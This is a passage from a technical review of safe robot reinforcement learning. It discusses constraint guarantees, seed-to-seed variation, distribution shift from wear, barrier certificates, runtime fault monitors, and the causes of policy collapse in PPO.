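where $B$ limits how much one episode can contribute to any component of the estimated gradient and $\bar\delta$ is the permitted failure probability per update. The drone's network has more than 131,000 parameters, and its training took about 4,000 updates. With $B = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a total failure probability of 5 per cent, the formula requires about 640 million episodes for each update. The experiment used 8,192 simulated drones for about a quarter of a second each.

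The limit used in training is also less closely tied to the probability of an accident than it appears. The designers wanted at most 10 per cent of the humanoid's episodes and 5 per cent of the drone's to contain a violation. Constraining that probability directly tended to stall learning, so they limited a discounted sum of costs instead. Discounting loosens such a limit, as it did for the wall robot in the opening section. With their discount factor of 0.99, the proven upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 3 for the humanoid and 115 for the drone. Since no probability can exceed 1, these bounds guarantee nothing. Mestres and colleagues describe a stricter cost limit that would restore the guarantee but make the policy more cautious.

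The simulated results were better than the theory requires. Over five training runs per task, the method produced far fewer violations than plain PPO at comparable reward. On a squatting task, the method was also safer than two standard constrained algorithms. PPO with a safety penalty in its reward was about as safe on that task, but only with the right penalty weight, which designers cannot know in advance.

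The policies then ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone without further training. For the humanoid, the simulator had varied pushes to the body, floor friction, and errors in the centre of mass and the joint sensors. For the drone, it had varied speed, thrust, drag and delays. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, and show photographs and videos of the humanoid crawling and squatting. They do not report how many hardware trials they ran, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

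A direct test would take about ten minutes of flight time. If 59 ten-second flights in a row contain no violation, that shows with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of such flights contain one. For the humanoid's limit of 10 per cent, 29 episodes without a violation would be enough.

### Why one tested policy says little about the next

Such a test would apply to only one network. If the engineers train again with the same code and simulator, they get a different policy, because training depends on random choices such as the network's starting weights and the exploration noise. A number called the seed fixes these choices.

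Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance varies between random seeds on 59 simulated control tasks. They ran PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) with 100 seeds per task and changed nothing else. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed. They scored each run by its average return over the whole of training, so a low score can also reflect slow learning, but the failed runs stayed close to zero.

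The usual way of reporting results hides how much runs vary. Suppose 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560, which no run achieved, and the standard error is about 37, so the result looks precise. One standard deviation either side of the mean gives a range of roughly 190 to 930, which excludes every failed run. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles instead. In their tests of supervised learning, this distance was at most 5 per cent of the possible range of scores. SAC varied less than PPO, and adding normalisation layers to the network narrowed PPO's variation.

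Researchers often train only a few policies. If 30 per cent of runs fail, there is a 34 per cent chance that three runs will all succeed, and a 17 per cent chance that five will.

Results do not always vary much between training seeds. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks with three seeds each, and the final success rates differed little. The largest difference, between 82.5 and 92.5 per cent on picking up and placing a cylinder, could be due to chance in testing. Each policy had 40 trials, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals, 68 to 91 per cent and 80 to 97 per cent, overlap.

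Policies trained with different random seeds can differ in ways that appear only in tests on a real arm. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained a model called SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations. In ten trials of each version, the arm started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10, although the models' errors on held-out recorded data differed by only about 1 per cent. These policies learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the evidence that the seeds differ by more than chance is modest (p = 0.04). *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that the same trained network scored differently when retested, and that for another model, ACT, the four seeds at each amount of training data differed no more than repeated tests would.

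Reinforcement learning also adds variation because training runs with different random seeds can learn different ways of exploiting the simulator. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some policies for inserting a peg into a hole learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but required precise timing and an accurate gripper, and it tended to fail on the real robot. The researchers therefore trained several policies with different seeds, added random noise to their actions in simulation and kept the one that succeeded most often. Success under noise correlated well with success on hardware. Choosing a seed this way improves the policy that goes onto the robot, but each new training run needs the same selection and another hardware test.

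Engineers would like to replace some hardware tests with simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that a real trial and a simulated trial from the same starting position may correlate only weakly, and that the strength of the correlation depends on the task and the policy. A simulator that predicted an earlier policy's real performance well may therefore predict a new policy's performance poorly. The paper's experiments averaged simulations from 20 starting points within a two-centimetre square to get a steadier prediction for each real trial.

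## What happens to a fixed policy when its environment changes

Engineers usually freeze a policy once it has passed its hardware tests, so the robot runs exactly the network they tested. But the robot and its surroundings keep changing, and conditions begin to differ from those the policy was trained on. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

### How a worn part becomes a crash

Suppose the wall robot's policy drives it at one metre per second and starts braking 22 centimetres from the wall. With new brakes, the robot needs 16 centimetres to stop.

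| Loss of braking force | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0 cm | Stops 6.0 cm from the wall |
| 10% | 17.8 cm | Stops 4.2 cm from the wall |
| 20% | 20.0 cm | Stops 2.0 cm from the wall |
| 27% | 21.9 cm | Stops 0.1 cm from the wall |
| 30% | 22.9 cm | Hits the wall at 0.19 m/s |

The robot wears gradually but earns the full reward in the first four rows, so an operator who watches only the reward gets no warning before the wear causes a sudden failure.

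The network may also make the crash worse. In training, the robot had always stopped by the time it was six centimetres from the wall. With 30 per cent less braking force, it passes that point at 0.55 metres per second, a state that never occurred in training. The network still outputs an action, but that action depends on how it happens to extrapolate from the states in its training data. If it learned to move the robot slowly forward after a stop a little short of the zone, it might release the brake. Each such error leads to a state even further from the training data, where the next output is even less reliable.

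On a legged robot, the same feedback loop can end in a fall. A stiff knee straightens late, so the foot lands late and the body tips further than it did in training. The network then has to compute the next step from a posture that was rare in training.

### Which changes a robot can observe

Changes can be sudden, gradual or recurring. A sudden change, such as a heavy crate being placed on the robot's back, can happen in the middle of a run. Gradual wear is easy to miss because the machine changes little from one day to the next, so engineers have to compare it with its condition when new. A recurring change, such as a floor that is wet after each night's cleaning, is the easiest to prepare for because the training data can include both conditions.

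Environmental changes also differ in whether the robot's sensors detect them. In the benchmark that tested control rates, Cui and colleagues altered ten other properties of a simulated arm, one at a time, at five levels of severity. Moving a camera or raising the table changes the images the policy receives. A miscalibrated arm that executes every command in a slightly rotated direction leaves the images unchanged until the arm moves. Worn gripper pads show up only in close-range views from the wrist camera.

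Visible changes could still be harmful. Moving the main camera did the most damage, cutting average success at the middle severity from 93 to 45 per cent. Extra training on altered images raised one model's success from 70 to 87 per cent when the camera was tilted, but made almost no difference when the arm's commands were rotated. The distinction between visible and hidden faults carries over to reinforcement learning, but the figures don't, because these policies learned by imitation.

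A robot can often infer a hidden change from how it responds to commands. With new brakes, the wall robot loses 0.31 metres per second in each 0.1-second braking step, but with 30 per cent less braking force it loses 0.22. A policy that receives only the latest distance and speed cannot detect this difference, but adding the previous speed and command makes it possible.

### The case against freezing a policy

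Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. They name four sources of change after deployment:

- The agent's own actions alter its environment. Every hard stop, for example, wears the wall robot's brakes.
- The environment changes for reasons outside the agent's control, such as the seasons or ageing hardware.
- People change the goal. If a new rule requires robots to stay five centimetres from walls, a policy that stops at four breaks the rule without having changed at all.
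- Situations arise that a finite training phase did not include. The most dangerous are rare and very costly events that the agent treats as impossible.

Their argument starts from a definition that David Abel and colleagues proposed in 2023, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents never stop learning. An agent that has found the best possible policy can stop, as the program that solved checkers did. But most real environments are too complex for a finite network to represent fully or a finite training phase to cover. Whatever policy the engineers freeze, a better one will exist for some situations the robot meets. If the robot still receives a reward signal, freezing the policy keeps it from using that signal to improve.

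This shows that the best conceivable learner would keep learning, but not that any existing algorithm would outperform a frozen copy of itself by continuing to learn. "Best" here refers to performance, which may not reflect the damage done by exploring. Two of the paper's three case studies are software, namely a code-completion tool and Lyft's matching of drivers to riders. A bad code suggestion wastes a moment of the user's attention. The third, on the gap between simulation and hardware, shows that fixed policies fall short on robots, but not that robots learn safely in service.

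The argument also requires a reliable reward signal. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in a home is sporadic and that a deteriorating sensor can corrupt the signal. If the wall robot's range sensor starts reading five centimetres too short, the robot brakes early and stops 11 centimetres from the wall, just outside its zone. The sensor reads six centimetres, so a learner that relies on it counts the run as a success.

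In one experiment, an agent had to swing up and balance a simulated pendulum while its joint rusted. Friction grew roughly with the square of time, and the agent observed the pendulum's position and speed but not the friction. The agent learned continuously through a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers froze a copy of its policy and ran it without updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen copies matched the learner once the learner had converged. On the rusting one, they got worse because they had not learned the larger torques it needed, and this pattern held across 30 runs. The agent used a simple linear method with seven possible torques, not a deep network, and a simulated pendulum cannot break. The experiment therefore leaves out the main difficulties of learning on a real machine.

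### Changing a trained robot's body

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG policies on four simulated bodies without any disturbances, then changed one physical property at a time. In many cases, the policy failed completely. How much performance dropped depended strongly on which property changed.

The previous section's experiment with increasingly wide training ranges varied one property per body. The table gives the properties from both experiments, with values in the simulator's units.

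| Body | Altered after training | Varied during training | Normal value | Narrowest range | Widest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | Pole length and mass, damping of joint and slider | Pole length | 1.0 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.3–3.0 |
| Two-legged walker | Thigh and torso length, joint damping, ground friction | Thigh length | 0.225 | 0.225–0.25 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Four-legged robot | Shin length, torso density, joint damping, ground friction | Shin length | 0.25 | 0.25–0.3 | 0.25–2.0 |
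| Humanoid | Joint damping, ground friction, head size | Joint damping | 0.1 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.1–1.2 |

Pole length matters so much to a fixed policy because it changes how fast the pole falls. The time a pole takes to topple grows with the square root of its length, so a pole 0.3 times as long as the original falls about 1.8 times as fast. Pushes timed for the original pole then come too late.

The ranges are less uniform than their labels suggest. The humanoid's narrowest range, nominally the easiest, starts at six times the normal damping, so it excludes the normal value.

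Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also tried a cyclic version of the training. Instead of drawing a new value at random for each episode, they raised the value by a small random amount each episode and reset it to its lower limit once it reached the upper one, like equipment that wears out and is replaced. Wider ranges slowed learning for both algorithms in this version too. The researchers noted that slow, steady change might allow an algorithm to adapt along the way, but they did not report that either algorithm did so.

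The cycles were also very short. At the stated step sizes, the pole went from shortest to longest in roughly 12 to 17 episodes, so an agent trained for 30,000 episodes experienced about 2,000 cycles of wear and replacement. Such training resembles domain randomisation more than it resembles a machine wearing out once over several years. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a policy would perform if a part first became worn after training.

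### Why a safety certificate lapses

A barrier certificate is a proof of safety for a particular policy on a particular machine. In the version that Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use, it is a function $B$ that is zero or negative wherever the machine may start, positive in every unsafe state, and satisfies

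$$B\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) \le \lambda\,B(x), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

in every state $x$ that is not unsafe. Here $f(x,\pi(x))$ is the state that follows when the policy acts. If $B$ starts at or below zero, it can never become positive, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state. The proof depends on the dynamics $f$, the policy $\pi$ and the set of unsafe states, and a change in any of the three can invalidate it.

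The earlier barrier function for the wall robot, $h = x - v^2/2b$, is positive in safe states. At 17 centimetres from the wall and one metre per second, $h$ is one centimetre, so the robot counts as safe. If the brakes lose 10 per cent of their force, the robot needs 17.8 centimetres to stop and hits the wall. The computed value of $h$ is still one centimetre, because the formula still uses the old braking force $b$.

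A designer can plan for some wear by proving the robot safe for every braking force down to 80 per cent of the original. The robot then has to allow 20 centimetres to stop instead of 16. If the force drops below 80 per cent, the robot may still avoid a crash, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

Lv and colleagues repair a certificate after a new obstacle appears where the machine used to move freely. They draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old policy and certificate outside the box, and look for a new certificate inside it.

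The certificate is a neural network whose last layer multiplies features by weights. The first stage of the repair changes only these weights and keeps the policy and features fixed. The safety conditions are then linear in the weights, so a standard linear program can search for weights that meet them. The program checks the conditions on a grid of states, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between. If no suitable weights exist, a second stage also adjusts the policy inside the box. If that fails too, a third stage retrains both the policy and the certificate there.

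Finally, the method checks the border of the box. Even if each certificate is valid in its own region, the machine might leave the box in a state that the old certificate does not cover. The method therefore requires the certificate's value to satisfy the same kind of inequality whenever the machine crosses the border in either direction.

Lv and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four small control problems, with five new obstacles in each. They compared it with retraining the policy and certificate for the whole state space.

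| Problem | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | Failed within 7,200 s | 932 s | 86 s |

Local repair succeeded every time, and later repairs were faster because they started from the previous one. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 times comes from only three comparisons, in which repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast as full retraining, because full retraining failed in all other cases. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2 per cent lower than the original policy's. Repair also depended on the size of the box. On the pendulum and the mountain car, it failed when the box was 0.6 times its default size and needed local retraining at 1.4 times.

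The robot must not enter the affected region during the repair. At one metre per second, the wall robot covers its two-metre run in two seconds, so it would have to stop and wait. The grid also becomes impractical for complex machines. With 100 points per quantity, a state described by two quantities needs 10,000 grid points, and one described by ten needs $10^{20}$.

The method does not address worn brakes, because it assumes that the dynamics are known and unchanged. A worn brake alters the robot's motion in every state where the robot brakes, not just inside a box. Engineers would have to notice the wear, measure the new braking force, and prove safety again across all states.

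### False alarms and late alarms

One way to notice such a change is to test, while the machine is running, whether its safety certificate still holds. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this for machines whose behavior is partly random in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*. Their certificate $B$ is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe set, and must not rise in expected value from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability that the machine ever leaves the safe set is at most the starting value of $B$.

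The monitor measures the change $\delta_t$ in $B$ at each step and multiplies the results into a running score:

$$M = \prod_t (1 + \lambda_t\,\delta_t)$$

The weight $\lambda_t$ sets how strongly the monitor reacts and must be small enough that no factor is negative. If the certificate holds, the score does not tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ during an episode is at most $\alpha$. The monitor raises an alarm at that threshold, so the designer can limit the rate of false alarms by choosing $\alpha$.

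The guarantee limits false alarms but not the delay before an alarm. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05, which puts the threshold at 20, $\lambda$ is 10, and $B$ starts at 0.05. If a fault makes $B$ rise by 0.02 per step, the alarm comes after 17 steps, when $B$ is 0.39 and there is still time to act. If a sudden fault makes $B$ rise by 0.5 per step, the alarm comes after two steps, when $B$ is 1.05 and the robot may already be in an unsafe state.

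Reducing false alarms also delays the detection of real faults. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a robot that makes 200 runs a day could average up to ten false alarms a day. Lowering that limit to one every five days requires $\alpha = 0.001$, and the alarm for the slow fault then comes after 38 steps, when $B$ is already 0.81.

A robot without a certificate can instead monitor whether it still responds to its actions as it used to. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained networks on fault-free runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. Their detector measures each prediction's error, compares it with the usual error at the same point in an episode, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Adding a second network that predicts backwards in time brought no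 clear benefit, contrary to their expectation, and they recommend the simpler forward version.

The comparison with the same point in the episode was essential because prediction errors normally drift during a run. Without it, a detector can appear to find a fault in the second half of an episode just because the errors have drifted by then. Eight of the 15 detectors tested reported faults in runs that had none. In an earlier study by the same group, one detector's score fell from 0.90 to 0.54 after this correction, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

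The best detector scored 0.958 across six simulated environments. But when its threshold was low enough to catch 95 per cent of the steps after a fault began, it also flagged 12.8 per cent of the steps in fault-free runs. A robot running continuously would have nearly eight seconds of false alarms per minute, so a designer would have to raise the threshold and accept more missed faults. Averaging over 20 steps makes faults easier to tell from noise but delays the alarm. If half of those steps have to be abnormal before the score crosses the threshold, the wall robot, which takes ten steps a second, travels a metre before the alarm.

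When wear builds up between runs, there is more time to detect it. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) summarises each episode with two statistics, its mean and its similarity to the training data. The paper reports about 600 times less computation than competing detectors, with accuracy about five percentage points higher on average. Such a summary is better suited to detecting slow brake failure than a fault that causes a crash within the same run.

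After an alarm, a simple controller has to take over and work under the conditions that caused the alarm. If the wall robot's brakes have lost half their force, the backup controller must stop the robot with those weak brakes, which takes 32 centimetres at full speed. The alarm therefore has to come at least that far from the wall, and the backup has to be designed for the worst braking force rather than the normal one. False alarms waste time and may also lead operators to ignore alarms. If a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and a false alarm once in ten, operators see about 100 false alarms for every real one.

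### Keep, retrain or continue learning

Engineers can keep the policy fixed, retrain it offline and release a new version, or let it learn in service.

The best argument for a fixed policy is that engineers can maintain the machine instead of changing the network. If they measure the wall robot's braking distance every week and replace the brakes before braking force falls by 20 per cent, the policy stays within the conditions they tested, and its safety record remains valid. Experiments by Cui and colleagues suggest that small deviations need not matter much, since success was 91 per cent at the mildest level of change, compared with 93 per cent normally. Behdin and colleagues object that fixed policies either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has its own risks. But routine maintenance is a familiar intervention that most machines need anyway. Maintenance does not help with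 changes outside the machine, such as new obstacles or different floors.

Offline retraining can adapt a policy to those changes while keeping the dangerous practice in a simulator. Engineers can use recorded data to update the simulator, train a new policy and test it before release. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of adaptation, but criticise it because people must decide when to retrain and performance declines between releases. Each release also needs new safety evidence, because the old policy's accident-free hours do not show that the new one is safe. A retrained policy can also perform badly if the change is later reversed. A policy retrained for brakes that have lost 30 per cent of their force might start braking at 29 centimetres. After a mechanic fits new brakes, the robot would stop 13 centimetres from the wall, outside its zone.

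A policy that keeps learning after deployment can adapt to unanticipated changes and to differences between individual machines without waiting for the next release. Lyft's researchers reported that a matching system that kept learning from live results let drivers complete millions of additional rides a year and raised annual revenue by more than $30 million. They validated it by alternating between policies in live operation, but still noted that an algorithm that can update itself is difficult to trust. On a physical machine, the agent also needs a safety filter whose model of the machine stays accurate as the parts wear.

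If a robot's main problem is predictable wear, maintaining the machine is the safest choice. Retraining is better suited to lasting changes in the robot's surroundings. Learning during deployment makes most sense where conditions change faster than engineers can release updates and mistakes are recoverable. It also requires an algorithm that remains stable over months of operation, and some agents' performance collapses during long training even when their environment stays the same.

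## Policy collapse in agents that keep learning

An agent that keeps learning after deployment can adapt to worn brakes or a new floor, but the same updates can ruin a policy that worked. Policy collapse is a large and lasting drop in performance while the agent is still training. It can happen even when the environment has not changed, so a robot may pass all its tests, keep learning in the same room, and be unable to do its task a few weeks later.

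Three other problems can look much the same to an operator who watches only the reward.

| Problem | Example for the wall robot | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy collapse | It used to stop in its zone and now fails most runs, despite further training | Reward falls and does not recover |
| Loss of plasticity | It works well until its brakes change, then relearns more slowly than a new network would | A freshly initialised network overtakes it on the new task |
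| Catastrophic forgetting | It learns to stop on a wet floor and can no longer stop properly on a dry one | Its score drops when it returns to the old conditions |
| Stalled plateau | It succeeds in 80 per cent of runs and never improves | Reward stays flat although a better policy exists |

An agent can lose plasticity without any visible sign while its task stays the same. Its policy collapses when conditions change and it cannot relearn. In a constant environment, loss of plasticity can explain why an agent does not recover from a bad update, but something else has to cause that update.

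### From sorting images to a walking ant

Psychologists noticed around 2000 that small neural networks learned examples added late in training less well than the ones they started with. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024; preprint first released in 2023) showed how large the effect can become in modern networks. A network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, then two other kinds, and so on for 2,000 tasks. It classified 89 per cent of test images correctly on an early task and 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network. The later tasks were no harder, so the drop came from the network.

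In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues repeated 100 times a reinforcement learning experiment that they had called preliminary in the preprint. PPO controlled the eight joints of a simulated four-legged "ant" and earned reward for moving forwards with little effort. Every 2 million steps, the researchers changed the friction between the feet and the floor, so the ant had to relearn how to walk. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

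More surprisingly, PPO also failed when the friction never changed. Over 50 million steps and 30 runs, average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. A wall robot that takes ten steps a second would reach 3 million steps after three and a half days and 20 million after 23 days. The original PPO paper compared algorithms on seven simulated robotics tasks in runs of one million steps, well short of the point where the ant's performance began to fall.

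The problem also occurs outside PPO and walking tasks. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that agents that learn value functions lost the ability to learn good policies while cycling through a series of Atari games. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) studied methods such as PPO that learn only from their current policy's experience. They considered the earlier evidence for these methods somewhat ad hoc, so they tested several environments and kinds of distribution shift.

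Reinforcement learning is especially prone to these problems because the data change even if the environment does not. As the wall robot improves, it spends more time near the wall and less time wandering, so its network receives different inputs and has to predict different returns.

### Units that stop learning

Many networks consist of units that compute

$$h = \max(0,\ w\cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the input and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. If $w\cdot x + b$ is negative for every input the network receives, the unit always outputs zero. Its gradient is then also zero, so no update changes it. Suppose a unit in the wall robot's network computes $\max(0, 1-x)$, where $x$ is the distance to the wall in metres, and so responds only within the last metre. If one large update moves $b$ from 1 to −1, the unit can never become active again, because a distance is never negative.

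Dohare and colleagues found that up to 25 per cent of units had died after a series of 800 image tasks under ordinary gradient descent. With Adam, the standard optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, the share levelled off at around 60 per cent. Most units in the collapsed ant's network had also become dormant.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated bodies, with five seeds per setting. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the bodies. In the collapsed policies they analysed, every unit in the last hidden layer had died. The output then depended only on a constant, so the agent chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. A wall robot with such a policy would be as likely to drive when it was two centimetres from the wall as when it was two metres away.

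### How falling feature rank defeats PPO's limit

PPO is supposed to prevent sudden damage by removing the incentive to change any action's probability by more than about 20 per cent per update. This limit applies to each sampled state separately, so it relies on a change for one state hardly affecting the others. That is reasonable only if the network represents different states differently.

Feature rank measures how varied a network's internal features are. Moalla and colleagues calculate it by recording the outputs of the last hidden layer for a batch of states and counting how many independent directions account for 99 per cent of their variance. During training, the rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of simulated body and type of network unit.

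They used a toy example with a rank of one to show why this matters. Each state $s$ has a single feature $\varphi(s)$, and the probability of braking is

$$\pi(\text{brake}\mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z\varphi(s)}}$$

where $z$ is the only quantity that training adjusts. Take two states in which braking is better than usual, with features 1 and 3, and start at $z=0$, where both probabilities are 0.5. PPO's limit for both is 0.6. The second state reaches it at $z = 0.135$ and stops contributing to the update. The first state continues to push $z$ up to 0.405, where its own probability reaches 0.6. By then, the probability in the second state is 0.77, which is 54 per cent more than at the start.

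If the two features have opposite signs, raising the probability of braking in one state lowers it in the other, even though braking is better in both. The clipping rule works as designed in each case but does not limit the change.

In the Atari experiments, the probability ratios went furthest past the limit when the rank was lowest. Moalla and colleagues infer that a poor representation weakens the limit, and that the resulting large changes damage the representation further. They claim this causal link only for the period around the collapse. The rank declines gradually beforehand, while the reward may still look healthy.

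### Adam's mismatched memories

Adam adjusts each weight using two running averages, one of the recent gradients $g$ and one of their squares:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \text{step} = \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first average covers roughly the last ten gradients and the second covers roughly the last thousand.

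Suppose the gradients have long been steady and then become ten times as large, for example because the floor has changed. After ten such gradients, $m$ has grown to 6.9 times its old value but $\sqrt{v}$ to only 1.4 times, so the step is almost five times its normal size. This happens when the network's experience is least reliable. If both decay coefficients are 0.99, the step after ten gradients is about 0.6 times its normal size. Matched coefficients guarantee that a step never exceeds $\eta$, because the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares.

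On the ant with changing friction, matching the coefficients made PPO's decline much less severe but did not stop it. Moalla and colleagues also tried matching them, and separately tried clearing both averages after each batch of experience. On Atari games, both changes raised the feature rank and sometimes improved performance, but neither was enough to prevent collapse.

### Shrinking exploration noise

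For continuous actions, PPO usually draws each command from a bell curve, $a = \mu(s) + \sigma\xi$, where the network computes the mean $\mu(s)$, $\xi$ is a standard normal random number and $\sigma$ sets the amount of exploration. Training also adjusts $\sigma$, which tends to shrink once the agent behaves well because random variation then mostly lowers the reward.

Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues argue in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (preprint, October 2026) that this shrinkage destabilises learning. When $\sigma$ is small, a tiny shift of the mean changes the probabilities of actions a great deal. If the wall robot explores with $\sigma = 0.5$ metres per second, raising the mean by ten centimetres per second makes an action one standard deviation above the original mean 20 per cent more probable. With $\sigma = 0.05$, raising it by one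 centimetre per second has the same effect.

They proved a lower bound on the expected size of the gradient $g$ for a batch of $N$ samples:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\| \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{4K\sqrt{2N}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma^2}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|J\|^2}$$

$J$ measures how strongly the mean action responds to changes in the network's weights, and $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ is the noise the agent used to collect the batch. $K$ is large when rare, huge gradients dominate the average, and $\kappa$ relates the gradient of PPO's objective to the gradient of the log-probabilities. Within one update $\sigma$ is close to $\sigma_{\text{old}}$, so the bound grows as $1/\sigma$. A second bound, on the steepest curvature of the loss, grows as $1/\sigma^2$. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by 100.

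Curvature limits how large a step the learner can safely take. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature $c$, each gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta c$. If $\eta c$ is 0.1 at $\sigma = 0.5$, each step closes a tenth of the distance. At $\sigma = 0.05$, $\eta c$ is then 10, and each step lands on the opposite side of the minimum, nine times as far away.

The theorems assume independent samples and actions drawn from a bell curve with the same $\sigma$ in every dimension. The bounds grow at the stated rates only if the other terms do not shrink along with $\sigma$. This condition is most doubtful for $\kappa$, because less varied actions have more similar outcomes, so the true advantages shrink with $\sigma$, much as they do with the time step. If the advantage is proportional to the action's deviation from the mean, this shrinkage cancels the growth and the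 gradient stays the same size. But PPO programs commonly rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the cancellation and also magnifies the errors in the advantage estimates.

Grieco and colleagues therefore measured the terms. They trained a simulated seven-joint Franka arm to reach target positions, resetting $\sigma$ to its initial value of 1 every 500 iterations. Over 30 seeds, $\kappa$ and $K$ neither vanished nor grew without limit. The fitted exponents were 1.24 for the gradient and 2.20 for the curvature, so a tenfold cut in $\sigma$ multiplied the gradient by about 17 and the curvature by about 160. They knew of no efficient way to estimate the constants behind the curvature bound, so its assumptions remain unchecked.

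Over the ten cycles, the fitted curvature rose about ninefold at $\sigma = 1$ and nearly fourfold at $\sigma = 0.1$. Shrinking noise cannot explain these increases, so the resets also revealed a second influence.

They then repeated the experiment with the ant and changing friction, using 100 seeds and recording $\sigma$. In standard PPO, $\sigma$ collapsed together with the reward, and it stayed higher with the remedies that worked. To test whether $\sigma$ was a cause, they took the values of $\sigma$ over time from a successful run with weight regularisation and imposed them on standard PPO, which then performed similarly to the regularised version. This is good evidence that $\sigma$ accounts for much of the failure on this benchmark. However, the ant's policy has eight separate noise levels, and the researchers tracked only their average, so the theorems do not strictly cover this case.

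### Disagreement over the cause

PPO probably collapses in more than one way. Moalla and colleagues found that collapsed policies were more random than before, whereas Grieco and colleagues found policies with hardly any randomness left. Differences between the settings could explain this. Atari games have a fixed list of actions and no $\sigma$. On the simulated bodies, Moalla and colleagues used a network that computed the noise level from the current state, while in Grieco and colleagues' analysis $\sigma$ is a separate number that is the same in every state.

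Every proposed warning sign also has exceptions, and the image experiments by Dohare and colleagues contain several. Networks trained with Adam lost far more plasticity than those trained with ordinary gradient descent, although their weights were about the same size. Networks trained with Shrink and Perturb, which pulls all weights towards zero and adds a little noise, kept almost all their plasticity despite having a lower rank than ordinarily trained networks. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without changing the share of dead units, the size of the weights or the rank.

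*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* offers another explanation. Just before a network fails to learn a new task, the loss stops curving in nearly all directions, which leaves gradient descent few useful directions to follow. Grieco and colleagues derive a related result for PPO: as $\sigma$ shrinks, at most $n \times N$ directions of curvature dominate the rest, where $n$ is the number of action dimensions. In their arm experiment this limit is about 172,000, but the policy network has only about 6,700 weights, so the theorem restricts nothing there. It matters only for small batches or large networks.

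Some plateaus are not caused by damage to the network. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, compare PPO to a search for the bottom of a bowl using noisy directions. In one test, they minimised the squared distance from a target in 50 dimensions and added noise to every gradient. By calculation from their settings, the search eventually hovers about 4.5 units from the target with a step size of 0.9, and about 0.5 units away with a step size of 0.1. A step size of 0.003 would eventually bring it within 0.08 units, but 16 per cent of the original distance remains after 300 steps.

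PPO changes the policy after each batch of experience, and the limited size of each batch makes these changes noisy. If the changes are too large given this noise, the policy jumps around a good solution without settling on it.

Beukman and colleagues tested this idea with an agent that had to control 512 different simulated bodies. When its performance stalled, its gradients and policy changes were still large. They then resumed training from the stalled network but kept the policy closer to its earlier versions, which makes each update smaller. The agent began improving at once and eventually performed as well as one trained that way from the start. It would not have recovered so easily if its network had lost the ability to learn. Loosening the limit on policy changes in an agent that was performing well lowered its performance to the level at which the first had stalled.

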